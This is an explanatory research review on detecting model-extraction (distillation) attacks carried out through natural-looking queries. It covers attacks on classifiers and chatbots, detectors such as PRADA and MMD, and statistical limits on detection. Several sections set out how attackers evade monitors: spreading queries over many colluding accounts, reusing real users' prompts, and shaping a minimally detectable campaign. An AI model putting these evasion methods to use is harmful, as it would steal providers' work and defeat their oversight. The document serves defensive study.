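# Can model extraction through natural, benign-looking queries be detected?

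## How a model can be copied with ordinary questions, and what its provider sees

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model using its answers to queries. A company trains a model, keeps the model's parameters (the numbers fixed by training) on its own servers, and sells access through an API, an interface that lets customers' programs send inputs and receive outputs. Someone who collects enough of these inputs and outputs can train a second model on them to do much of what the first does, without the cost of building the first. Engineers call this kind of training distillation, and they call the first model the teacher and the second the student. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but distillation becomes extraction when the teacher's owner has not allowed it.

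Providers want to detect extraction while it is happening, but the queries may be ordinary. Training a student model to do arithmetic from a chatbot's answers requires arithmetic questions, which schoolchildren also ask. Some researchers hold that many harmless-looking queries still form a pattern when a monitor examines them together. Others hold that no test can distinguish extraction queries from real users' queries if the two match. A third view is that providers should stop relying on wording and look at volume, topic coverage, accounts and timing. Judging between these views requires knowing what extraction needs and which parts of it the provider can see.

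### From questions to a copy

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed that the attack worked on commercial services. Their simplest case was logistic regression, a model that turns a weighted sum of *d* input features into a probability. Each reported probability gives the attacker one equation, so about *d* + 1 queries are enough to solve for every weight. In 70 seconds and with 650 queries, they copied a digit-recognition model they had placed on Amazon's service. The copy matched the original's answer on every input they tested.

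An attacker has to copy a larger neural network by imitation instead of algebra. The attacker chooses a set of inputs, sends them to the teacher, and stores each one with its answer. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this collection a transfer dataset. The attacker then trains the student on it, usually starting from a pretrained model that anyone can download, until the student's outputs on those inputs resemble the teacher's.

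Two measures tell how good the copy is. Accuracy is the share of test questions that the student gets right. Agreement, or fidelity, is the share on which the student gives the teacher's answer, right or wrong. Tramèr and colleagues defined the corresponding error over a test set *D* as

R(f, f̂) = (1/|D|) · Σ d(f(x), f̂(x)),

where *f* is the teacher, *f̂* the student, and *d* is 0 when the two answers coincide and 1 when they differ. They computed it once on inputs distributed like the training data and once on inputs drawn uniformly from everything the model accepts. A copy can do well on the former and badly on the latter, and an attacker who wants a working product will mostly care about the former.

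### Knockoff Nets

The classic case of copying with natural inputs comes from image recognition. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) assumed an attacker who doesn't know the victim's training data, its architecture, or even what its output categories mean. They trained four classifiers as victims, one each for everyday objects, 200 species of birds, indoor scenes, and grading eye disease from photographs of the retina. They drew their queries from public collections, including ILSVRC, a benchmark of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and 550,000 images from OpenImages, a collection gathered from the photo site Flickr.

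They compared two ways of choosing pictures to send to the victim. The random strategy draws from the whole collection, so it may waste queries on, say, dogs when the victim classifies only birds. The adaptive strategy uses a bandit algorithm, a simple form of reinforcement learning that tries different options and shifts towards those that have worked well. Here the options are the collection's categories. A picture counts as useful when the victim answers with confidence, when the answer falls in a class that has been rare in recent answers, or when the student still gets it wrong.

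The following accuracies are for 60,000 queries drawn from ILSVRC. The figure in brackets is the share of the victim's accuracy that the student recovered.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Student, random choice | Student, adaptive choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 78.8% | 75.4% (0.96) | 76.2% (0.97) |
| Bird species | 76.5% | 68.0% (0.89) | 69.7% (0.91) |
| Indoor scenes | 74.9% | 66.5% (0.89) | 69.9% (0.93) |
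| Retinal disease | 58.1% | 47.7% (0.82) | 44.6% (0.77) |

The bird result is surprising because only about 1% of the victim's bird classes also appear among the ILSVRC categories, so the student was first shown most of the species in the final test. It had learned them from the probabilities that the victim assigned to pictures of other things. Choosing queries adaptively helped a great deal when the pool contained the victim's own training images. On birds, 10,000 adaptive queries then worked as well as 60,000 random ones. With unrelated pictures the gains were small, and there was almost no gain on the retina model, which gave confident predictions for any input. Orekondy and colleagues also copied a commercial service that describes faces, and their students reached 76 to 82% of its performance for about $30 in queries.

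Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) repeated the attack in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* and confirmed most of the results. The copying worked well when the victim itself started from a public pretrained network. Against a small traffic-sign classifier built from scratch, the student recovered only 59% of the victim's accuracy, compared with 97% against a pretrained one. The two teams disagree about how much it protects a provider to return only the top label instead of all the probabilities. Orekondy and colleagues still recovered 76 to 84% of the victim's accuracy on the 256 object classes, while Atli and colleagues recovered 56%. A chat service can hardly withhold its answers in this way, since customers pay for the text.

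### From classifiers to chatbots

Text models turned out to be at least as easy to copy. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, attacked services built on BERT, a publicly released Google language model that developers adapted to narrow tasks. Their queries were either strings of random words or sentences and paragraphs from Wikipedia. For a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, 67,349 queries cost about $62. The copy reached 90.1% accuracy when trained on random words and 91.4% when trained on Wikipedia text, against 93.1% for the original. For a model that answers questions about a paragraph, the copies scored 79.1 and 86.1 out of 100 for word overlap with the right answer, against 90.6 for the original. The copies matched the originals less closely on queries unlike the questions people really ask. On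 new Wikipedia-based queries, the question-answering copy trained on Wikipedia text scored only 59.2 for agreement with the original.

Such queries were easy to spot. Even the "Wikipedia" queries for the question-answering model paired a real paragraph with a question made of words sampled from it, which no customer would send. Krishna and colleagues trained a classifier that separated these queries from genuine questions with about 99% accuracy. They noted that it helps only where attackers cannot easily collect real queries, and that a provider does not want to reject a valid question just because it is unusual.

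Both studies are now dated, though *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes this line of attacks as the technical foundation of today's distillation through many accounts. The teacher is now a large language model rather than a classifier that picks from a fixed list of labels. It writes out an answer, often with the steps that lead to it, and the student trains on the whole text. The attacker therefore wants to copy a skill, such as solving word problems, and needs prompts that exercise it. Datasets and logs of real conversations supply such prompts by the hundred thousand.

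*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) reports how much small models improved after training on different numbers of questions. A model with 360 million parameters began at 3.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It gained 7.5 points from 1,000 mathematics questions with worked answers, 10.4 from 3,000 and 15.9 from 10,000. The answers came with the dataset, not from a live teacher. A different small model gained 9.8 points from the first 100 questions and nothing more from the next 900. That model already had the skill and had only picked up the expected answer format, which Khilar calls elicitation. A jump in a student's score alone is therefore weak evidence that anything has passed from the teacher.

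### Three grades of natural query

A natural query is one that a legitimate user could plausibly have sent. This definition applies to single queries, but detection depends on how a whole campaign (all the queries sent for one extraction effort, through however many accounts) compares with the benign distribution, the probability distribution of the queries that legitimate users send. When applied to whole campaigns, "natural" can mean three rather different things, and much of the disagreement about detection comes from confusing them.

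Some queries are natural but unlike the service's real traffic, as when an attacker sends holiday photographs to a retina classifier. Atli and colleagues placed a filter in front of the models they attacked and trained it to tell legitimate images from the attacker's public photographs. For the retina and traffic-sign models, it correctly identified 99% of both kinds of image. For the model that classifies everyday objects, it caught 63% of the attacker's images and rejected 44% of the legitimate ones, which makes it useless there. The attack was the same for every model, so the difference came from how closely the attacker's photographs resembled the customers' images.

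Other queries are on-topic but come from datasets. A single mathematics problem is unremarkable on a chatbot that many people use for mathematics, but a few thousand problems from one dataset have a distinctive style and mix of subjects. Khilar spread such campaigns over 50 accounts, hidden among at most a few hundred, and three detectors that compare accounts caught them in 86 to 100% of weeks.

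Campaigns at the far end match real use, with the same subjects in the same proportions and the same phrasing. When Khilar's simulated attacker sent randomly chosen prompts from real users, the same three detectors caught nothing. Copying real prompts isn't always enough to achieve this match, because the selection can reveal a campaign even if no single prompt does. One of the detectors caught a narrow cluster of real prompts in 12% of the weeks used for development, compared with 1% for a random draw.

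Some findings that seem to contradict each other can both be right because they concern different kinds of attack queries. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, report that their detector flagged every batch made up entirely of attack queries, while Atli and colleagues concluded that a realistic attacker is "virtually undetectable". Liu and colleagues tested medical questions from an automated attack, reading-comprehension prompts and text derived from Wikipedia, whereas Atli and colleagues had in mind an attacker whose data come from the same distribution as the victim's.

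Atli and colleagues graded queries by how close they were to the victim model's training data, and assumed that customers send similar images. That assumption is reasonable for a bird classifier. The provider of a general assistant has to compare queries against its customers' traffic instead, which already includes homework, computer code and medical worries, so few natural questions would look out of place.

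### What the provider can observe

A provider does not see the student being trained. It sees requests, and must work from what they carry.

Monitors usually convert the wording of each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, so that software can compare thousands of queries at once. An account that sends 60,000 queries in a week may stand out by its volume, but a thousand accounts that send 60 each might not. Coverage means the range of topics that an account or group of accounts asks about, and how evenly its queries are spread across them. Somebody copying a skill may work through a whole subject, while ordinary users ask about only parts of it.

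Account data include payment details, network addresses and devices. A shared card or network address can link accounts that otherwise look separate. Timing data include the hours when requests arrive, the pauses between them, and whether several accounts start and stop together.

Research has concentrated on the wording of queries and what can be inferred from it. Liu and colleagues use only the text of queries, and note that a real service could add timestamps, account metadata and rate limits. Khilar deliberately omits such data to study the case where an attacker has removed every link between colluding accounts, which look separate but serve the same campaign. In this case, each account also sends no more queries than a typical user. A detector in this position is a query-only monitor, which has access to what each account asks but not to payment, network, device or timing data.

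### Detection as a statistical test

Each of these signals has innocent causes. A firm choosing between chatbots may well send thousands of similar questions on a schedule. The provider's decision is therefore statistical, and two numbers describe how good it is. The false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate cases that the detector flags. The detection rate, which statisticians call power, is the share of extraction campaigns that it flags.

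Liu and colleagues put the two together. Let P_b be the benign distribution, P_a the attacker's, and ρ the attacker's share of a batch of queries T. A detector h returns 1 for a batch it flags and 0 for one it lets through. The provider wants to

maximise Pr[h(T) = 1 | T ~ (1 − ρ)P_b + ρP_a]

subject to Pr[h(T) = 1 | T ~ P_b] ≤ α.

The upper line is the detection rate, and the lower line caps the false-alarm rate at α, a level the provider can tolerate. In practice, the provider scores many batches of past traffic that it believes are clean and sets the alarm threshold high enough that few of the scores exceed it.

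The cap on false alarms matters because legitimate accounts can far outnumber those in a campaign. Suppose a provider checks 100,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to a campaign, with a detector that flags 90% of campaign accounts and 1% of legitimate ones. It would flag 90 campaign accounts and 999 legitimate ones, so only about one flagged account in twelve would belong to the campaign. A stricter threshold that cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would flag only about 100 legitimate accounts, but it would also miss more campaign accounts.

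A rate means little without its unit, and these papers use different ones. Atli and colleagues count single queries, Liu and colleagues count batches of 1,500, and Khilar counts whole weeks. A false alarm in 1% of weeks is about one every two years, but wrongly flagging 1% of queries at a service that answers a million a day produces 10,000 false alarms daily.

If P_a equals P_b, attack batches and clean batches follow the same distribution, so every detector's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. A monitor set to raise a false alarm on one clean batch in a hundred will then flag one attack batch in a hundred.

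## The view that many harmless-looking queries still form a detectable pattern

The argument for this view is that people copying a chatbot query it for a different purpose than its customers do. Customers ask because they need something, and they stop once they have it. Someone copying the chatbot needs thousands of questions and picks them for what the answers will teach another model. A customer might have sent any one of those questions, but the whole collection would have the same mix of subjects, lengths and phrasings as customers' queries only by coincidence. A monitor that examines enough queries together should be able to measure the difference.

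Evidence of this kind builds up quickly. Suppose algebra accounts for 2% of legitimate queries and 10% of a campaign's. One algebra question proves nothing, since many customers ask them. But 1,500 legitimate queries should include about 30 algebra questions, give or take five, while 1,500 from the campaign should include about 150, a gap that would almost never occur by chance.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reasons in the same way in its February 2026 post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The post gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and to ground its conclusions in real data. The prompt looks harmless by itself, but Anthropic says the campaign is recognizable because hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it. A shared template is easy to spot, so the view is more interesting if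 it also holds for campaigns whose questions have little wording in common.

### Early detectors for image classifiers

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) described the first general-purpose detector for extraction. It assumes that attackers choose queries "to extract maximal information" and have only a few natural images. They send those first, then make more by altering each one by a fixed amount in the direction that makes the student less certain of its label. The victim's answers to the altered images help the attacker locate the boundaries where the victim switches from one label to another. Because the alterations are all the same size, the new images lie at unnaturally regular distances from the old ones.

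PRADA looks for this regularity in each client's queries separately. When an image arrives, the software notes the label that the victim assigns to it and measures the distance, in pixel values, to the nearest earlier image with the same label. To save memory, it compares the new image only with earlier ones that lay reasonably far from their own predecessors. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards any that lie over three standard deviations from the mean and tests whether the rest follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Distances between random points in a bounded space nearly do, so Juuti and colleagues expected legitimate queries to pass. The test, known as Shapiro–Wilk, computes

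W = (Σ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest distance, x̄ is the mean distance, and the constants aᵢ reflect the spacing of the sorted values in a normal sample. W is close to 1 for a bell curve and falls as the distances depart from one. PRADA raises an alarm when W drops below a threshold that the provider sets.

On a model that reads handwritten digits, two attacks of this type switched from natural to altered images after 100 queries, and PRADA caught them after 120 and 130, with no false alarms on simulated legitimate clients. Another attack began with images of random noise and changed to a more deliberate search after 5,000 queries, and PRADA caught it after 5,560. A traffic-sign model was harder to protect. PRADA missed one attack at the two lower thresholds. At a stricter threshold it caught the attack after 440 queries, but also raised many false alarms on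 the sequences of photographs that a car takes as it approaches a sign.

In most cases PRADA raised the alarm soon after the attacker switched from natural images to synthetic ones. It was therefore detecting the way the attacker made synthetic queries, which an attacker with enough natural images doesn't need. Juuti and colleagues left that attacker out of their study. They also acknowledged that an attacker could escape detection by imitating the normal spread of distances or by splitting the queries among enough clients. The method has not carried over to language either. When Liu and colleagues applied the original version to text, it flagged 51.6% of legitimate users' query streams and 49.0% of attackers'.

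In *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021) compared users' queries with known data instead of examining their spacing. Their system, VarDetect, keeps each user's last 100 images and measures how much they differ, as a group, from the victim's training images. It compares compressed versions of the images, produced by a neural network trained to separate the training images from noisy copies. The provider needs no examples of attacks. On all three image tasks, VarDetect with a suitable threshold flagged attackers who sent random noise, altered images or ordinary photographs, and it flagged no legitimate users.

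The photographs were the easiest kind of natural query to detect, yet they were harder to catch than the other attack images. Attackers could also hide by mixing in legitimate images. On a clothing-recognition task, VarDetect caught attackers when 15% of their queries served the attack but missed them when only 5% did.

### Comparing whole batches of text

Liu and colleagues, in the work of June 2026 that the previous section introduced, apply the same kind of comparison to text. They examine traffic in windows of 1,500 queries, which may come from one account, a group of accounts or a slice of the whole service. They convert each query to an embedding with a small public encoder and compare the incoming window with batches of past legitimate queries. The measure they use is a standard statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For a reference batch X of *m* embeddings and an incoming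 batch Y of *n*, it is

MMD²(X, Y) = [1/(m(m − 1))] · Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n − 1))] · Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] · Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ),

where the first two sums run over all pairs with i ≠ j and the third over every pairing of a query in X with a query in Y.

The function k measures how similar two embeddings are. Liu and colleagues use k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which equals 1 for identical embeddings and shrinks towards 0 as the embeddings move apart. The width σ sets how fast it shrinks, and Liu and colleagues average over four widths so that the result does not depend on a single one.

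The first term is then the average similarity between two different reference queries, and the second is the same average for incoming queries. The last term subtracts twice the average similarity between a reference query and an incoming one. If both batches come from the same distribution, all three averages are about equal and the total is close to zero. If they come from different distributions, queries resemble others in their own batch more than those in the other batch. For example, if the average similarity is 0.60 among reference queries, 0.70 among incoming queries and 0.55 between the two batches, the total is 0.60 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.20.

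Liu and colleagues set the alarm threshold without any attack data. They draw 1,000 pairs of batches from past legitimate traffic, compute the statistic for each pair, and use the 95th percentile as the threshold. They then score an incoming window by its average discrepancy from 20 reference batches. The threshold should flag 5% of clean windows, and with a single reference batch the detector flagged 5.3%. Averaging over 20 batches removes much of the chance variation, which explains why the false-alarm rate in the main experiment was only 0.3%.

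That experiment covered fourteen pairings of attack queries with legitimate ones. The detector caught every window in which attack queries made up 25%, 50% or 100% of the total. It caught 93.7% of windows with a 10% share and 59.0% with a 5% share. The closest competing method scored each query by its distance from the centre of legitimate traffic, adjusted for how widely that traffic normally varies. It caught more windows at the 5% share (70.5%), but it also flagged 14.2% of clean windows, which would be far too many false alarms for a real service.

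### Dilution and contamination

Detection falls at small shares because MMD squares the distance between the average positions of two batches, measured in a space that the function k defines. Replacing a share ρ of a legitimate batch with attack queries moves its average position a fraction ρ of the way towards the attack's, and squaring the distance turns ρ into ρ². At a 10% share, the expected signal is 1/100 of that from a pure attack, and at 5% it is 1/400.

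The same reasoning applies to the reference pool, which the provider assumes to be clean. If attack queries already make up a share *c* of the pool, the expected value becomes

(ρ − c)² · MMD²(P_a, P_b),

where P_a and P_b are the distributions of attack and legitimate queries, as before. Only the gap between the two shares matters.

Liu and colleagues tested contamination by adding attack queries to the pool, and their results fit this formula closely. The detector flagged about 1% of windows or fewer when ρ and *c* were equal, 57 to 63% when they differed by five percentage points, and 90 to 94% when they differed by ten, regardless of which was larger. When the pool was 10% contaminated, it flagged 93.9% of clean windows and none of the windows with a 10% attack share. A provider whose records already contained a large campaign could therefore miss the campaign and flag legitimate customers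 instead. Even 1% contamination cut detection of windows with a 5% attack share from 59.7% to 31.0%.

Longer windows counteract dilution because chance variation in the statistic shrinks in proportion to the number of queries. On five of the pairings, lengthening the window from 100 queries to 1,500 raised the detection rate for a 5% attack share from 1.2% to 74.4%. Since the signal depends on ρ², each halving of the attack's share requires a window about four times as long. Detecting a 1% share 74.4% of the time would take roughly 37,500 queries.

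Few customers send even 1,500 queries in a short time, so a provider will usually have to pool many accounts to fill a window, and a campaign may be a very small part of the pooled traffic. Long windows also help only if legitimate traffic changes little from one window to the next. Traffic was stable in these experiments, where every clean window was a random draw from a fixed dataset. But customers' interests change, and Khilar found that the same test raised false alarms in 11.6% of weeks of real chat traffic.

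### Where the attack queries came from

The high detection rates also depend on which queries Liu and colleagues compared. Twelve of the fourteen attacks drew on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and four of those used random words, which are not natural queries. The legitimate queries came from datasets for particular tasks, such as judging film reviews or sorting news stories. The table gives detection rates for eight of the pairings at the two smallest attack shares.

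| Attack queries | Legitimate queries | Caught at 5% share | Caught at 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading-comprehension questions in a fixed template | Questions from the same dataset, without the template | 100% | 100% |
| Wikipedia text | Full film reviews | 100% | 100% |
| Wikipedia text | Sentences from film reviews | 52.7% | 100% |
| Machine-generated medical questions | Real users' medical questions to a chatbot | 46.7% | 100% |
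| Wikipedia text | News stories | 28.0% | 99.3% |
| Wikipedia text | Sentence pairs for a test of logical inference | 11.3% | 100% |
| Wikipedia text | Reading-comprehension questions (SQuAD) | 4.0% | 60.7% |
| Wikipedia text | Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 4.0% | 51.3% |

Encyclopaedia text stands out among film reviews because they differ in subject and style. SQuAD and BoolQ, in the bottom rows, are built on Wikipedia passages, so the attack resembled the legitimate queries much more closely. There the detector caught only 4% of windows when attack queries made up 5% of the traffic, even though the attacker made no attempt to hide. It still caught every window of pure attack traffic in both cases. This supports the view, since two quite similar sources can still differ measurably over 1,500 queries.

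In the top row, both sides used questions from the same dataset, so the difference must come from the text the attacker added around them. This result supports Anthropic's remark about repeated prompts.

The medical pairing is the most relevant to a modern chatbot because its legitimate queries came from WildChat, a public log of real ChatGPT conversations, and its attack questions covered the same subject. However, an automated procedure wrote the attack questions, and such questions can differ from patients' own in style and topic. Detection at a 5% share also varied widely between the three runs, so the average of 46.7% is only a rough guide.

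The results cover only the first two of the three grades of natural query. Wikipedia text sent to a film-review classifier belongs to the first grade, and the medical and reading-comprehension attacks belong to the second. None of the fourteen attacks tried to match the subjects and phrasing of real users, so the 100% detection rate for pure attacks is weak evidence of how well campaigns of the third grade can be detected.

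Liu and colleagues tested an attacker who tries to blend in by modifying an existing attack that selects Wikipedia text to copy a film-review classifier. They changed its selection rule in two ways to favour queries closer to legitimate ones. Detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to 70% with one rule and 78% with the other, but stayed at 100% for shares of 10% and above. The students' accuracy dropped from 76.4% to about 67% under both rules.

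The queries that blended in better were also less useful for training, which seems to support the argument from purpose, though the source of the queries may explain much of the loss in usefulness. An attacker choosing among encyclopaedia passages can match film reviews only to a limited extent, and the closest passages are not necessarily the most instructive. An attacker with a stock of real film reviews would hardly face this trade-off, since the reviews would match the legitimate traffic and also be good training material. Liu and colleagues describe the test as representative rather than exhaustive, and mention larger pools of queries and paraphrasing as possible ways to evade the detector more effectively.

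A later benchmark from an overlapping team came closer to testing the missing case. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, ran the MMD detector against two ways of collecting 1,000 questions. The first expanded three seed questions using templates and follow-ups to the model's answers. The second took questions from a fixed pool, 80% of which came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real users' chatbot conversations, and the rest from public test datasets. The detector flagged all 20 batches from the first method and none of the 20 from the second.

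Each batch in this benchmark held only 50 queries, and four clean batches are too few to give a useful false-alarm rate. A longer window might well have picked up the fifth of the pool that came from datasets. The contrast between the two methods is still informative because both were tested with the same detector and batch size. Liu, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the detectors respond to differences "caused by the querying procedure". A campaign that reuses real users' questions leaves far fewer of these differences than one that generates its questions by machine.

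The argument from purpose assumes that the best questions for training a student model differ from the ones users ask. This is plausible for an attacker who wants a single skill, such as medical reasoning, and has to write or collect questions that exercise it. It is much less plausible for an attacker who wants a general assistant, because that model has to do well on whatever users ask, so users' own questions are close to ideal training material. An attacker who can obtain a representative sample of them has no reason to depart from the benign distribution. If the attacker's queries match that distribution exactly, pooling more of them does not help a provider detect the extraction.

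## The view that queries matching real users' cannot be told apart from them

The argument from purpose does not settle the case of an attacker whose queries follow the same distribution as customers' queries. Atli and colleagues considered this case in 2019, after building a detector that worked well against easier attacks, and concluded that no detector could catch such an attacker. Their reasoning was informal, but probability theory supports it by setting limits on what any monitor can detect from the queries alone. The same mathematics shows that attackers who match users imperfectly have much less of an advantage.

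### A detector that relies on unfamiliar images

Atli and colleagues built their filter against Knockoff Nets from ResNet-101, a public network already trained to recognise objects. They kept its parameters fixed, replaced its last layer with logistic regression, and trained the new layer to separate the victim's training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. The filter classifies each image without reference to earlier ones, so an attacker cannot get past it by spreading queries across many accounts.

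The filter worked on retina scans and traffic signs but failed on everyday objects because of how much the attacker's images overlapped with legitimate ones in each case. None of the retina model's classes appear in ImageNet, and hardly any of the bird classes do, but 42% of the everyday-object classes do. On birds, the filter correctly identified 93% of both the attacker's photographs and the legitimate ones. On everyday objects, Atli and colleagues also tried three existing methods for spotting unfamiliar images. When the methods rejected as many legitimate images as the filter did, two of them caught 87% and 88% of the attacker's photographs, compared with the filter's 63%. When they were set to pass 95% of legitimate images, all three caught only 5% to 13% of the attacker's. Switching the attacker to photographs from OpenImages, which the filter had not seen in training, changed the filter's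 rates by at most three points.

An attacker who knows what the victim model is for can collect the right kind of images from public datasets, search engines or data vendors. Atli and colleagues expected that the filter would then do no better than chance, passing only 50% of legitimate images. They argued this without running the experiment. A provider could instead set the filter to pass 99% of legitimate images, though it would then also pass 99% of the attacker's.

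The closest test on a chatbot is the October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, in which the MMD detector missed all 20 batches drawn from a pool of mostly real users' prompts. Two other detectors, SEAT and PRADA, each flagged only one of the 20. SEAT, which looks at how similar pairs of queries are, had flagged every batch of template-generated questions. PRADA also flagged one of the four clean batches. The test is small, but the three detectors measure different things and all failed on the same queries.

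### The limit on any test

However complicated a monitor is, it ends up dividing all possible batches of traffic into those it flags and those it lets through. Call the flagged set F, and let P_a and P_b now describe whole batches from the attacker and from legitimate users. The detection rate is P_a(F), the false-alarm rate is P_b(F), and the difference between them is

P_a(F) − P_b(F) = Σ [P_a(x) − P_b(x)], summed over the batches x in F.

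This sum is largest when F contains exactly the batches that the attacker is more likely to send than legitimate users are. Its largest value is called the total variation distance:

TV(P_a, P_b) = ½ Σ |P_a(x) − P_b(x)|, summed over all batches.

The factor of ½ is there because the batches that favour the attacker and those that favour legitimate users contribute equally to the sum. The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never produce the same batch. For every monitor, therefore,

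detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + TV(P_a, P_b).

*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) uses an equivalent form, in which the false-alarm and missed-detection rates of the best possible test add up to 1 − TV.

Take the earlier example in which algebra makes up 2% of legitimate queries and 10% of a campaign's. If the campaign differs in no other way, the distance for a single query is 0.08, and a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch at most 9% of the campaign's queries. The distance grows when the monitor looks at longer batches. To bound its growth, Bash and colleagues use another measure, relative entropy:

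D(P_a‖P_b) = Σ P_a(x) ln[P_a(x)/P_b(x)].

Relative entropy adds up over independent queries, so a batch of *n* queries has *n* times the relative entropy of one. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance for the batch is at most √(nD/2), where D is the relative entropy for one query. If D is 0.00001, the distance for a batch of 1,500 queries is at most 0.087, so a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch fewer than one such batch in ten.

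When the distributions are identical, D and TV are zero for batches of every size. A better encoder or a longer window cannot change this, because anything the monitor computes from the queries has the same distribution in both cases. Unlike limits that rest on computational hardness, this limit applies even to a monitor with unlimited computing power. But it covers only the data the monitor has. If the monitor also had payment records, P_a and P_b would have to include them, and the two distributions might no longer match.

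*Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on detection for a related problem, in which an attacker repeatedly queries a classifier to find an input that fools it. Defences against that attack look for new queries that are too similar to recent ones. Natural queries used for extraction need not have even this similarity.

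The idea that matching distributions defeat detection appeared earlier in steganography, the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking text or pictures. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) gives Cachin's 1998 definition, under which a hiding method is ε-secure if the relative entropy between ordinary texts and message-carrying ones is below ε, and perfectly secure if the two have the same distribution. *Provably Secure Universal Steganographic Systems* describes methods that achieve an exact match. Copying a chatbot is easier than hiding a message in this respect, because everything of value is in the chatbot's answers, so the questions can look ordinary without having to carry a hidden message.

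An exact match has to hold across everything an account sends, as well as for each query. Real users keep returning to their own subjects, whereas an account that sends random questions from thousands of people jumps between subjects. Khilar built campaign accounts this way, and no detector flagged them. Yet one detector scored a campaign week above a clean week in 88% of comparisons, when chance would give 50%. Each question was genuine, and Khilar attributes part of the difference to how the accounts combined them. A relay, which passes its own customers' requests to the model, might come closer to an exact match if it kept each customer's conversation together, but might not if it mixed customers within an account or forwarded only the most valuable requests. Khilar did not simulate relays, so how well they match real users remains unmeasured.

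### Legitimate groups that behave like a campaign

Detection can also fail when most legitimate users look nothing like the campaign, as long as some legitimate group occasionally does. Khilar calls this law matching, where "law" means a probability distribution. Suppose that each week, with probability π, a legitimate group appears with as many accounts as the campaign and the same joint distribution of queries, and that the rest of the week's traffic is independent of the group. Then every test with a false-alarm rate of at most α has a detection rate of at most α/π.

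The proof takes one line. A week with the campaign has the same distribution as a legitimate week in which the group appears, so

Pr(alarm | campaign) = Pr(alarm | group appears) = Pr(alarm and group appears)/π ≤ α/π.

The last step holds because an alarm in a week with the legitimate group is a false alarm, and false alarms have a total probability of at most α.

With α = 1% and π = 10%, the detection rate is at most 10%. Out of 1,000 weeks without a campaign, about 100 contain the legitimate group, and the monitor is allowed about 10 false alarms. Even if all 10 fall in weeks with the group, the monitor flags only one in ten of those weeks, and it must flag campaign weeks at the same rate. To catch 90% of these campaigns, a provider would have to accept a false-alarm rate of at least 9%, or nearly five false alarms a year.

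If the look-alike group appears every week, π is 1 and the detection rate cannot exceed the false-alarm rate. If it appears in fewer than 1% of weeks, the bound exceeds 100% and so does not limit detection. The result therefore matters only where look-alike groups are reasonably common. One plausible example is a company that uses several accounts to test a chatbot on published mathematics problems. Khilar concludes that a lasting defence needs some feature whose distribution differs between campaigns and legitimate groups.

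Persistence may be one such feature. The argument applies to a period of any length, but π must then be the probability that a legitimate group matches the campaign for the whole period. If each week has an independent 10% chance of containing a matching group, the chance of three such weeks in a row is one in a thousand. A three-week campaign is therefore much less likely than a one-week campaign to have a legitimate match, unless some legitimate groups are just as persistent.

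### What a small difference buys

When the match is close but not exact, a monitor can accumulate evidence over time. If the distributions of traffic with and without a campaign are both known, the monitor can compute P_a(x)/P_b(x) for each new observation *x*, such as a week's traffic. This ratio is how many times as likely the observation is with a campaign as without one. The monitor multiplies the ratios together and raises an alarm when the product reaches 1/α. Without a campaign, the product's expected value stays at 1, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. So α limits the chance of even one false alarm over the monitor's whole life, a much stricter standard than allowing false alarms in 1% of weeks.

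With a campaign under way, the logarithm of the product rises by D on average with each observation. It therefore takes about

ln(1/α)/D

observations to reach the alarm level. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that no test with the same guarantee against false alarms, and which is certain to catch the campaign eventually, can have a shorter expected time. Their proof assumes that the observations are independent.

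For α = 1%, ln(1/α) is about 4.61. If a week of traffic carries a relative entropy D of 0.5, detection takes about nine weeks. An attacker who imitates users well enough to halve D gains about nine more weeks. Khilar therefore says that imitation delays detection but doesn't prevent it, as long as D stays above zero. Detection is of little use to a provider, though, if the attacker has finished by then.

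Providers do not know P_a, so they cannot compute the ratios exactly. Khilar's substitute ranks each week's score against those of past weeks and turns the rank into evidence. With 320 past windows, one week can add at most 2.24 to the logarithm. Two weeks can add at most 4.48, just short of the 4.61 required, so even an obvious campaign takes about three weeks to trigger the alarm.

### The least detectable campaign

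An attacker who wants to copy a single skill would like to ask about it more often than users do. Khilar works out how to do this with the smallest possible relative entropy. Let S be the set of useful queries, *p* their share of legitimate traffic, and *c* the larger share that the attacker wants. For any distribution Q of the attacker's queries, the relative entropy splits into three parts:

D(Q‖P_b) = d(Q(S)‖p) + Q(S)·D_useful + (1 − Q(S))·D_other.

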